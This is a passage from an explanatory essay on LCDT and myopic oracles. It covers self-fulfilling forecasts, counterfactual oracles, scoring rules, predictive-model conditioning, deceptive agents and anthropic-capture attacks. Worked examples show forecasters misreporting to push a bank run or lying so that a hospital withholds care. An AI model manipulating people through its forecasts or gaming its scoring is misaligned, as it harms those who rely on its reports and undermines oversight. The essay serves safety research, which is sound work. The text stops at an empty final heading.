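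They would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, one that ignores every effect its answer has on the world. It then treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it sees only one forecast as right. They argue that for an oracle this amounts to following LCDT. Causal decision theory makes it ignore anything its choice is evidence of but doesn't cause, such as what copies of the same program will answer elsewhere. The "lonely" part makes it ignore its influence on other agents, and an answer can affect the world only if some agent reads it and acts on it. Ignoring that influence also stops the oracle from choosing answers that would get it easier questions later, since an agent has to decide to ask them.

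The last step of the argument depends on the tags, so the equivalence holds only for oracles whose diagrams tag every reader, human or software, as an agent. A trading program, for example, can read a forecast and sell shares within milliseconds. If the oracle's diagram treats that program as ordinary equipment, the path from forecast to price contains no agent, and an LCDT oracle will exploit it as it would any other path without one.

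Hudson and Treutlein also admit that nobody knows how to train a consequence-blind oracle, and they don't expect one to arise by default. They consider an oracle trained on historical data, where its forecasts couldn't have affected the outcomes. A consequence-blind oracle and a manipulative one can make identical forecasts on such data, so training provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

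### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simpler, invented version, a published forecast of p makes the chance of a run

c = 0.1 + 0.8p

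The newspaper judges the AI by squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. Squared error is a "proper" score, which means that a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief, provided that the forecast can't affect the event. Here it can. The expected error is (p − c)² + c(1 − c), where the first part measures how wrong the forecast is and the second how unpredictable the event is. Putting in the formula for c gives

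expected loss = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

A CDT forecaster minimises this loss, which is lowest at p = 0 and p = 1. Either forecast is wrong by 0.1, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the loss is only 0.1. The forecaster is indifferent between them. If it announces that a run is certain, it makes one 90% likely.

Suppose an LCDT forecaster's prior over its own forecasts averages 0.2. It then estimates the chance of a bank run at 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, regardless of what it publishes. It reports 0.26 because it treats the chance as fixed, and an honest report then scores best. Depositors read the forecast, and the true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.308.

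Only one forecast agrees with the chance it produces. Solving p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives p = 0.5.

| Forecast | True chance after publication | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CDT) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (CDT) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.26 (LCDT) | 0.308 | 0.048 | 0.215 |
| 0.5 (self-consistent) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The only fully accurate forecast has the worst possible score, and the CDT forecaster, which understands its influence perfectly, uses that understanding to misreport. The LCDT forecaster honestly reports what it believes when it decides, though that belief is mistaken, and it has no reason to push the bank towards ruin or rescue. Its forecast is closer to the truth than either of the CDT forecaster's forecasts, and in this example it cannot be wrong by more than 0.08, whatever its prior.

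LCDT removes the incentive to cause a run, but the forecast still affects depositors and can still cause harm. The safest forecast would be 0, which keeps the chance of a run at 0.1, and a CDT forecaster might happen to publish it. The LCDT forecast triples that chance.

The two CDT forecasts tie because the numbers are symmetrical. The newspaper example in Oesterheld and colleagues uses a curved relationship with three self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 1, which makes a run about 95% likely. They also prove that, for smoothly varying random relationships, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the chance it produces, unless it lies at the edge of the range. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make the mismatch arbitrarily small, but only by penalizing errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others.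 No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

A forecaster that recognises its influence need not exploit it. Hudson and Treutlein think that training may favour a policy of reporting honest probabilities, because maximising the score takes extra calculations that bring no benefit on historical data. A forecaster with this policy would publish an accurate probability of 0.5 here, and the bank would fail half the time.

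An LCDT forecaster can end up in the same place. Suppose a newspaper asks it the same question about a series of similar banks, and after each forecast its developers set its prior to the forecast it just published. The forecasts rise from 0.26 to 0.308, then to 0.346, and continue towards 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues study this procedure, which repeatedly holds the outcome fixed and chooses the best forecast for it, as a way to get honest forecasts. It works in that the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability shrinks to zero, but which self-consistent forecast it reaches depends on the starting point and not on any goal. In their newspaper example, a forecaster that starts just below 0.6 moves down to 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 moves up to 0.9.

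For long-range questions, Arun's post on recursive forecasting, written for Redwood Research, proposes that developers ask an AI in August what it will forecast in September, then in September what it will forecast in October, and so on until the event. They would score each forecast against the next one and only the last against the facts. Arun warns that the forecasts may be self-fulfilling. Several AI labs might ask whether their competitors will stay cautious, hear that most will speed up, and speed up for that reason. Arun thinks that remedies such as LCDT models have other problems and would at least need modifying to fit the scheme.

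The post doesn't specify the modifications, but the bank example suggests one difficulty. Because each forecast in the chain is a separate decision, an LCDT forecaster won't try to make its next forecast easier to match, which is good. But if the September forecaster has read what the August one published, the August forecaster has again used its prior in place of its real answer. The gap between 0.26 and 0.308 could then recur at every step.

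### Hiding the answer

One can also break the link between the answer and its readers in reality instead of in the AI's model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle". With a small probability, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

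Since only hidden answers earn a reward, the oracle does best by reporting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models this with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

Suppose that depositors who see no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of 0. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.1, depositors read it, and the true chance becomes 0.18. An LCDT forecaster certain that it would publish 0 would also report 0.1. The advantage of the counterfactual oracle is that depositors sometimes do see no forecast, so developers can train it on the real outcomes in those cases.

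Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had correctly learned to predict what profits would be if its forecasts were not published.

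For some purposes, the AI should describe the world in which nobody reads its answer. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted harm. A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank, for example, needs to know what will happen if nobody acts on a warning. Holtman's version of the design hides the answer only in the AI's planning model, so people can read every real answer. This is convenient, but it requires the model to predict correctly what would happen if nobody read the answers.

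The original version is slow, because the oracle learns only from the rare hidden answers. It also limits which questions people can ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must try the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. And if an answer is hidden, they must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

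Hudson and Treutlein doubt that people would show such restraint, since they will want the answer and can always rephrase the question. They also describe two companies, each with a counterfactual oracle that assumes nobody will see its own forecast but people will see the other's. In the bank example, if depositors respond the same way to either forecast, each oracle reports 0.1 plus 0.8 times the other's figure. The two agree only at 0.5, so hiding either answer no longer prevents a self-fulfilling forecast.

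### One forecast for each action

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each action that people might take in response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be right. But two conditional forecasts can both be right if one predicts many infections without distancing and the other predicts few with it.

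This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists if one knows only the causal diagram. In the bank example, asking about a run with and without a government deposit guarantee wouldn't be enough, because depositors would still read the forecasts and react.

Even when the condition holds, the forecaster can still influence the outcome through the choice of action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to give extra care to a type of patient who has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely claims that more than 90% would die with extra care, the hospital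 withholds the care, so the lie is never discovered. The expected error then falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because deaths are easier to predict at 90% than at 20%.

An LCDT forecaster wouldn't tell this lie. It assumes that its answer can't change how likely the hospital is to choose each option, so it does best by giving the true figure for every option it thinks possible. The prior also stops distorting the answer, because it affects how likely the forecaster thinks each choice is, but not how many patients it expects to die after that choice. Conditional questions would therefore correct LCDT's error about the bank, and LCDT would remove the incentive to lie that those questions leave in place. But nobody knows how to train such a forecaster.

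Hudson's remedy works with forecasters that do see their influence on the decision. The hospital asks two of them and gives each its own accuracy score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a case that is easier to predict, because that raises both scores equally. For each option, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster claims that 95% would die with extra care and the other honestly reports 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the liar's expected loss is larger by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56. If both lie, either can improve its score by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the facts. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee honest forecasts for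 the chosen action.

Boeken and colleagues offer two other remedies. One rewards the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which requires someone to write down what the decision-maker values. The other subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that only the gap between forecast and reality counts. In the bank example, this second method would lead a CDT forecaster to report 0.5. But it needs repeated cases to estimate the gap, and it doesn't help choose between several self-consistent forecasts.

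Hudson also tested zero-sum scoring in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their overall accuracy improved early on but then fell, because they had learned to steer the choice towards predictable outcomes, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model reduced steering it had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to steer.

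The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and they show only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecaster can still influence what the diner orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner chooses something cheap.

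## The case for accepting the loss and using the system to predict people

Shimi and Hubinger accept that an LCDT agent is a poor adviser, because they never wanted it to advise anyone. They want a system whose faults people can notice while they can still fix them, and they want to give it a job in which the missing links to people don't matter.

### Correction from outside

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Collman suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space. It expects its deleted future self to go on giving the same answers, so it sees no downside to gaining the extra space. Hubinger had no objection. An agent that deletes itself will do so in training, where developers can see it and change the system.

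Most work on corrigibility tries to make the agent help with its own correction. The agent then needs a good model of its overseers and a reason to care what they decide, and a mistake in either can make the correction fail. Hubinger's approach requires neither, because developers retrain the model by changing its parameters, which works whether or not the model has a reason to accept the change. But the developers do need reliable evidence of how the model will behave, which LCDT is meant to provide by making the agent defect in deployment only if it also defects in training.

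LCDT falls slightly short of that. It addresses faults that an agent would deliberately hide, but not faults that appear only in circumstances absent from training. For example, a scheduling system trained on data without leap years may mishandle 29 February without hiding anything.

Collman also asked how developers would arrive at an agent that behaves well in training. Since an LCDT agent ignores any harm that affects its goal only through people, it will behave unacceptably under almost any goal that leaves room for side effects on people. Hubinger answered that the agent's goal should be to output whatever HCH would output, which leaves no room for such side effects.

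### Predicting a person, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge design is safe, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the one HCH would give and 0 otherwise. The agent believes HCH would say "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3.

Its causal diagram contains the person who receives the question in HCH, the copies this person consults, the answer they reach, the agent's output, and a score that compares that output with HCH's answer. Arrows run among the people, from their answer to the score, and from the agent's output to the score. No arrow runs from the output to any of the people, so LCDT cuts no arrows and the agent outputs "yes", as a CDT agent would.

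Collman at first thought LCDT would block this, because the score lies downstream of people's decisions. Hubinger explained that an LCDT agent can influence a variable that people also influence, as long as it does so by a path that doesn't go through them.

The agent also needs the links between the simulated people. Shimi and Hubinger considered a stricter rule, Symmetric CDT, which cuts those links as well. An agent using it would model the people in HCH as ignoring one another's answers, so it couldn't predict HCH, which consists of people consulting each other.

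Using an LCDT agent to predict people can recover some of the helpfulness that LCDT removes. An LCDT oracle has no reason to write "1 mg" instead of the easily misread "1.0 mg". But if its task is to predict what a careful pharmacist would write, it writes "1 mg" because the pharmacist would. If the pharmacist would first ask which patient the dose is for, it outputs that question. The agent reproduces the effects of the pharmacist's concern for the reader without sharing that concern.

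Long-term planning works the same way. One commenter found it odd to call a system myopic if it had to think years ahead to imitate someone who does. Shimi replied that the system works through the person's plans only to find out what they would do next. It doesn't adopt the plans or choose its output to make the person's later actions easier to predict.

Developers could instead train a model to copy recorded human behaviour. Shimi expected simulation to apply more widely, because a system can model processes that nobody has observed, including HCH. But nobody can look up HCH's real answer about the bridge, so developers can't directly check the prediction.

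### Why the agent leaves its target alone

A predictor can raise its score by predicting better or by making its target more predictable. Suppose a system predicts what a clerk will write today and tomorrow, and the clerk reads today's prediction after finishing today's work. The system's best prediction for today matches the clerk's text with probability 0.9, and the system then has a 0.5 chance of predicting tomorrow's text correctly. A worse prediction for today matches with probability 0.7, but it unsettles the clerk so much that tomorrow they just send the standard reply, which the system can predict with certainty.

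A CDT agent adds today's expected score to tomorrow's. Its best prediction totals 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the prediction that unsettles the clerk totals 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, so it unsettles the clerk. An LCDT agent cuts the causal links from its prediction to the clerk's later decision and to its own later decision. Tomorrow's expected score is then the same either way, so the agent compares only 0.9 with 0.7 and gives its best prediction.

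The self-modification problem in Shimi and Hubinger's post arises when the agent has to match a target inside the system. Before answering, the agent can change the algorithm it will use. If it only has to imitate an outside person, a CDT agent sees no benefit in changing it, because its later self will already choose what CDT recommends. But if the agent has to match its internal model of HCH, and can rewrite that model too, CDT recommends rewriting it. In the bridge example, the agent could make every simulated person say "yes" and raise its expected score from 0.7 to 1. The engineer would then learn nothing about the bridge from the agent's answer.

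An LCDT agent that gives itself a prior probability s of making this change expects a score of 0.7 + 0.3s whether it makes the change or not. If rewriting takes any effort, the agent doesn't change the model. Hubinger argued that it would also never replace LCDT with another decision rule, because no rewrite appears to achieve anything. Slightly relaxing LCDT removes this protection. Shimi and Hubinger tried a variant that cuts a path only after it has passed through one other decision, and found that the agent modifies itself in every problem that allows self-modification except plain imitation.

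The protection still depends on a tie, which any direct benefit from rewriting the model would break. For example, the agent would rewrite the model if doing so freed some memory and the agent valued free memory directly. The protection also works only if the diagram tags the simulated people as agents.

### Agents inside the simulation

Collman argued that if a person is tagged as an agent, an accurate simulation of that person should be too, because it responds to everything as the person would. This creates a problem, because an LCDT system then treats its actions as having no effect on what its simulated people say, even though it runs the simulations.

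For example, suppose the system can simulate one of the consultants in HCH either roughly or carefully, and automatically passes on the answer. The rough simulation matches the real consultant with probability 0.6 and the careful one with probability 0.9. A match is worth 1, but the careful simulation uses extra computing power, which reduces its value by 0.05. A CDT system runs the careful simulation, which has an expected value of 0.85. An LCDT system that tags the simulated consultant as an agent calculates that the answer will be equally good either way. The only difference left in its calculation is the computing power, so it runs the rough simulation and is wrong 40% of the time.

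Removing the tag would fix this, but it would also restore the system's incentive to make the simulated people always say "yes", because the link that lets it improve its simulation also lets it manipulate the target.

Hubinger had argued that LCDT was valuable partly because it let a system work out how to simulate efficiently and how to divide its resources between methods. In reply to Collman's objection, Hubinger agreed that it was "a real concern with LCDT", but only for systems that actually run agents internally, since the goal of predicting an agent causes no problem by itself. An LCDT system would try to make its predictions without running any agents, which might be safer, though Hubinger admitted that doing this efficiently might be impossible.

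Collman couldn't see how a faithful simulation could avoid being an agent as a whole. Describing it as a collection of non-agent parts would not help, because the same description would apply to a real human and leave them unprotected. Collman added that a system might create agents by accident while adjusting its simulation. A system that believes it can't influence agents would struggle to avoid creating them.

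Hubinger hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for inferring which variables depend on which, would help divide a system's decision into smaller computations. Collman thought that redrawing the diagram would not fully resolve the difficulty. Developers could avoid part of the difficulty by fixing the simulation's settings themselves, and they can still improve the model during learning, when LCDT cuts no causal links. But the system would then do much less of the optimising that Hubinger hoped to make safe.

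### Hostile targets and hostile copies

If the system accurately predicts what a liar would say, its output will be a lie, and LCDT does not prevent this. Hubinger expected HCH to be honest, while Shimi was less sure. Holtman also worried about accidental errors, since a small flaw in the model of one human could grow as copies consult further copies. Collman hoped that a model that accounted for its own limits would accumulate uncertainty instead of errors.

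Shimi and Hubinger saw some gain in safety even if the target is deceptive, because the simulator has no reason of its own to hide how the simulation works or to interfere when researchers compare simulations. They also expected its explicit model of HCH to be easier to understand than a neural network trained to act like HCH. Collman replied that the system only has to run its model, not understand it, so the explicit part could be a thin wrapper around something opaque. Shimi answered that researchers would at least know which part of the causal model represented the human. Collman's argument is stronger, because a diagram with a single box labelled "HCH" gives LCDT everything it needs without showing how HCH reaches its answers.

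Another commenter described an attack that needs no deception. A hostile agent runs 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards each copy that takes the action the hostile agent wants. The reward comes from a simple rule that checks the copy's output. That rule isn't an agent, so LCDT leaves the link to it intact. If the original can't tell whether it is one of the copies, it may act to earn the reward.

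Suppose that in the real world an honest answer scores 0.9 on average and the hostile agent's preferred answer scores 0, while a copy gets 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for anything else. If the answering agent assigns probability p to being a copy, its expected score is 0.9(1 − p) for honesty and p for the preferred answer, so the attack works once p exceeds about 0.47. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 versions puts p at 0.999. Even a single copy would be enough, since p would then be 0.5.

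The commenter suggested that agents might need better prior beliefs or a different decision theory, and that some training methods might already produce suitable beliefs. LCDT offers no defence because it restricts influence through agents and does not specify where an agent should think it is.

### From a decision rule to careful prompting

By 2023, Hubinger still proposed using models to predict people but had largely dropped LCDT. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) mention LCDT only as one possible way to get a consequence-blind predictor. They think it would be extremely hard to control which decision theory a model learns, and they aren't sure that decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor.

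Hubinger and colleagues start from language models, which learn in pre-training to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They suggest treating a pre-trained model as a model of the world combined with a model of the "camera", the process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt then works like an observation, and the model predicts what would most probably come with it. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote as if it were presenting a solution.

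They call this "conditioning" the model. Their main proposal is to describe situations in which able people do difficult work, such as alignment research, without AI, and then read what the model predicts these people would write.

They still want the predictor to be myopic, making each prediction as good as possible and never using one to make later ones easier. But they hope to get this from training rather than by cutting links. Once a model understands the world well, the goal of predicting the next piece of text takes very little extra information to specify, while a goal such as satisfying human preferences takes a lot. Training on prediction should therefore be less likely to produce a deceptive agent that has a simpler goal of its own and only pretends to pursue the intended one.

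Hubinger's later post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that purely predictive training has continued to produce predictors, not agents, through substantial increases in scale. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from this source has fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%. In practice, the main problem of this kind has been misaligned personas, the characters that a model takes on. This resembles the problem of the deceptive target, since a sound predictor can still portray someone dangerous.

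Hubinger and colleagues think the greatest danger of conditioning is that the model will predict a malign AI when its users want it to predict a person. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1% to the existence of a hidden AI that could fake any prompt text. Seeing the prompt raises the model's probability that the AI wrote it to about 9% if people would produce such text with probability 10%, and to about 91% if they would produce it with probability 0.1%. The model is therefore less likely to predict a human author when users ask for more impressive work.

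Users can try to describe a world where powerful AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a prompt can only supply observations, and an AI that already exists could fake them. The proposal is therefore limited to what a group of very capable people could achieve in perhaps five years. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If each attempt independently has a probability p of predicting a malign AI, users should expect to get such a prediction after about 1/p attempts.

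HCH fits this scheme badly. Practical ways of approximating it train a model on its own outputs, which makes the model more likely to predict an AI, or itself, when it should be predicting a person. The many-copies objection also applies here, as "anthropic capture", where a future AI might run simulations of the predictor to control what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues think no prompt can solve this, because a simulation could contain the same prompt. They think a solution would need a model with a fixed representation of the physical process that produces its data, and probably tools for looking inside the model to confirm that it has one.

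They still call conditioning the safest known way to use a model's abilities up to the human limit. That judgement assumes that users are careful, and one careless prompt could undo their work.

### Predictors that misjudge their own later moves

Even an accurate predictor can plan badly when people use it as an agent. An LCDT agent assumes that its later choices follow a fixed prior. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) finds that some predictors behave as if they made a similar assumption, although nobody built it into them, and calls this predictor-policy incoherence.

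Their simplest example is a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. To turn it into a player, one tells it that the game will end in a win and then plays whatever it predicts. Random players win a quarter of the games they start with diamonds and half of those they start with hearts, so two thirds of winners start with hearts. The model also starts with hearts two thirds of the time, because it chooses its first card as if a random player were going to play the rest. If it started with diamonds, it would always win, because it would then predict two more diamonds, the only winning continuation.

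The model wins two thirds of its games. An LCDT agent with an even prior over its later cards would win only half, because it would value diamonds at one quarter and hearts at one half, and so would always start with hearts.

Retraining the model on its own games corrects the mistake. Each time developers do this and again ask for a win, the chance that it starts with diamonds rises, from one third to one half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this general kind, repeating the process leads to the best possible strategy, as long as the original players sometimes tried every move.

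They tested the idea on tic-tac-toe, with a small model trained on all 255,168 possible games. Asked to win against a random opponent, it scored 0.71 on average when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. One round of training on its own games raised this to 0.82, and a second raised it to 0.83. Its score when it moved second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although the extra training contained only games in which it moved first. But the measured incoherence for the first player fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. The theory predicts a fall only in the long run. The experiment therefore shows that retraining improved play, but not that reduced incoherence was the reason.

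A second experiment tested a related mistake, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence. The model learned from experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten settings, because the last five changed from game to game. It learned that the lock opens once someone flips the last switches, which is true of experts. When it guessed those settings itself, it still predicted that the lock would open. Training on its own attempts cut the measured error in this prediction from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%.

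Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, distinguish coherence from playing well. In their example, a runner can take a safe path, which succeeds with probability ¾, or a ridge, where the next turn leads to either certain success or certain failure. A model trained on runners who turn at random, when asked for success, takes the ridge 40% of the time. If it always turned correctly and chose each route in proportion to its resulting chance of success, it would take the ridge 57% of the time. It would then be coherent but not optimal, because always taking the ridge would guarantee success.

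None of this harms strict simulator use, since a model that predicts random players should predict bad moves. It becomes a problem when people want a capable agent, because the training that makes the model a better agent also teaches it to predict its own behaviour instead of people's. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes keep these limitations on purpose, by choosing training data that leave a powerful agent mistaken about what it can control. The data would then produce the error that LCDT deliberately introduces by rule.

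### How far today's assistants are from this use

The most used AI systems of 2026 advise people and act for them. After pre-training such a system, developers reward it for answers that people rate highly or for completing tasks. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human ratings remains a predictor, now of a particular kind of helpful character. The training might instead turn it into an agent that pursues high ratings. Karwowski and Douglas still describe how this kind of training relates to conditioning as an open problem.

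An assistant also has to say truthfully that it is an AI, but if it accurately predicted a human's answer, it would say it was human. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking the model to predict a person who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answer. They admit that such an odd request could make the first model more likely to predict an AI.

The larger gap is that an LCDT agent would see no point in trying to get a person to do something. An assistant that books a hotel room, for example, has to get a receptionist to reserve it. A simulator could produce the message a good travel agent would write, but someone else would have to decide to send it.

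## The case that the rule distorts the agent's model of the world

When an LCDT agent is only predicting people, it never uses most of its false assumptions. Joe Collman and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined those assumptions in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. They thought LCDT's causal cuts make the agent plan with a picture of the world that could not be true, which they considered worse than making it unhelpful. Collman did not see how such an agent could predict anything reliably.

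### The burning kite

Byrnes was the first to raise the problem that an AI's action can change which options a person has, as well as which one they choose. Byrnes asked how the agent can treat the person's decision as independent of an action that removes one of their options. Shimi answered that the fixed prior covers this too, because the agent averages over the sets of options the person might have, just as it averages over the choices they might make.

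Collman tested this answer on an example in which a person is flying a kite. The agent can remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, each with probability one third. If the agent burns the kite, the person can only gesticulate.

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10% chance to burning the kite. It then expects the person to move the kite left with probability 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3, to move it right with probability 0.3, and to gesticulate with probability 0.4. These probabilities stay the same when the agent considers burning the kite. But LCDT keeps the causal link from the fire to the kite, because the kite is not an agent. The agent therefore predicts that the kite will certainly be ash and that the person has a 60% chance of moving it left or right.

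Collman saw a difference between this and the ordinary case of ignored advice. To assume that someone will ignore you, you only have to believe something strange about how they think, but no way of thinking would let them fly a kite that no longer exists.

### Collman's dilemma

Collman turned the example into a general argument. In any plausible model of the real world, an action that has any consequences changes, at least slightly, the options that some people will have later. An LCDT agent must believe that it cannot influence people's decisions or the options they choose between. So either it believes that its actions do nothing, and so has no reason to prefer one to another, or its model contains contradictions like the one in the kite example.

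The first premise is hard to deny as a statement about physics. Even printing a sentence on a screen lets somebody read it. But an agent plans with a diagram, and every usable diagram leaves things out. If the diagram has no arrow from the printed sentence to anybody's options, LCDT has nothing to cut and no contradiction appears. Collman could fairly reply that leaving out an arrow doesn't remove the effect. The omission matters for the agent's choice only if the omitted effect would change how the agent ranks its actions.

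Collman asked for an example in which an LCDT agent changes a person's options and still draws sensible conclusions about the combined result. Shimi replied that there is no such example and that none is needed, because simulating HCH doesn't require changing anyone's options. Collman answered that the agent changes people's options whether or not the task requires it.

Shimi has the stronger argument for pure prediction. Suppose the agent's score depends only on its output and on HCH's answer, and the output can't affect that answer. Each output then has the same expected score whatever the agent believes about kites, so contradictions elsewhere in the model can't alter its choice. But Collman's premise applies fully to almost any other job. A robot that clears snow, for example, is meant to change where people can walk.

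The second premise depends on how the diagram represents options. LCDT's definition covers only links into decisions. If "the kite exists" is a separate variable that affects both what the person decides and what the decision achieves, LCDT cuts the link to the decision and keeps the link to its outcome. The agent can then know that the person's movements will achieve nothing, but it is still wrong about which movements the person will make.

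### What the edited model computes

According to Koen Holtman, a model of this kind would predict that, after the fire, the person makes all the right gestures for moving a kite to the left, perhaps holding a line with nothing on the end. Holtman found this weird but objected to calling it a contradiction. A causal model computes each variable from the ones that feed into it, so it always produces a score for every action.

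Collman largely accepted this. By "incoherent", Collman meant only that the model no longer corresponds to any clear set of possible real worlds, and worried that a flawed model would produce flawed outputs. Holtman shared this worry. Editing a model can put its learned parts in situations unlike anything in their training data, and the resulting actions may be ineffective, inappropriate or dangerous.

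Holtman's own agents also plan in a false world, but it is more believable because a computer could really run a different program. His designs change only the model's description of the program running inside the agent's computer, not its description of the physical world. When Collman suggested that Holtman's agents plan in a coherent false world and LCDT agents in an incoherent one, Holtman agreed, as long as coherence is treated as a matter of degree.

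Collman noticed that how badly the score can go wrong depends on how someone draws the diagram. One could define the kite as existing if the agent didn't burn it, or as existing if its owner is able to fly it. These definitions always agree in the real world, but they can disagree once LCDT has cut its links.

To see how this affects a decision, suppose the agent gets 1 if the kite is in the air at noon and 0.1 for the warmth of a fire. As before, its prior on burning the kite is 10%, and the person flies an intact kite with probability two thirds. In diagram A, the kite is in the air if it exists and the person moves it. Diagram B requires only that the person moves it, since nobody moves a kite that doesn't exist.

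| Diagram | Action | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remark on the weather | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| A | Burn the kite | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | Remark on the weather | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| B | Burn the kite | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A CDT agent leaves the kite alone under either diagram, but an LCDT agent leaves it alone under A and burns it under B. More data won't tell a learner which diagram to use, because the diagrams differ only in the case where a person moves a kite that doesn't exist, which never happens. LCDT makes the agent's choice depend on this case, which a CDT agent never has to consider.

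Byrnes suggested comparing the agent's outlook to the smoking lesion problem, where a CDT agent expects smokers to get cancer more often but doesn't count this against smoking. An LCDT agent might likewise accept that people don't fly burnt kites, but treat the presence of something to fly as settled before it decides. As Byrnes put it, the agent would think that the person won't move the kite, but not because the agent burned it.

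The comparison makes the agent easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice is wise. The diagram in the lesion problem is true, so giving up smoking wouldn't help. But sparing the kite would help, and the LCDT agent's diagram is, in Byrnes's words, "wildly implausible".

Hubinger's reply was the most direct: "I feel pretty willing to bite the bullet on this". In Hubinger's view, the contradictions arise only when the agent decides and don't affect what it learns, and the agent can still simulate HCH without deceiving anyone. Hubinger asked what bad things such an agent would do.

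### A repair and its price

Collman's own attempt to remove the contradiction adds a node directly after the agent's decision and treats this node as part of an agent. The node contains a prediction of the options people will have in future. Everything else that the action would change then follows from the predicted options.

Suppose the person won't take the kite out for another two months. An ordinary diagram runs from the fire to the ash, then to an empty cupboard, then to a person with no kite to fly. In Collman's diagram, the fire first changes the predicted options, which then lead to the ash and the empty cupboard. Taken literally, this would make later facts cause earlier ones, so Collman had some equivalent construction in mind.

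LCDT now cuts the link into the new node, and the agent's beliefs are consistent again. The agent expects the kite to survive with probability 0.9 and the person to fly it with probability 0.6, whether or not the agent lights the match. If the warmth of the fire also depends on the new node, it is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on average, and both actions are worth 0.61. The agent has no reason to burn the kite because it believes trying would make no difference.

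The repair avoids the second half of Collman's dilemma by accepting the first. A robot that waters a vegetable garden changes what the gardener can pick in August, so under the repair it would expect the same harvest whether it watered or not. Collman worried that an agent that believed its actions do almost nothing might be too limited to use.

It also offers little protection against side effects. If the warmth has its own arrow from the match that bypasses the new node, lighting the match is worth 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and not lighting it is worth 0.6. The agent lights the match for the warmth, believing that the kite will probably survive.

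### Small gains and large harms

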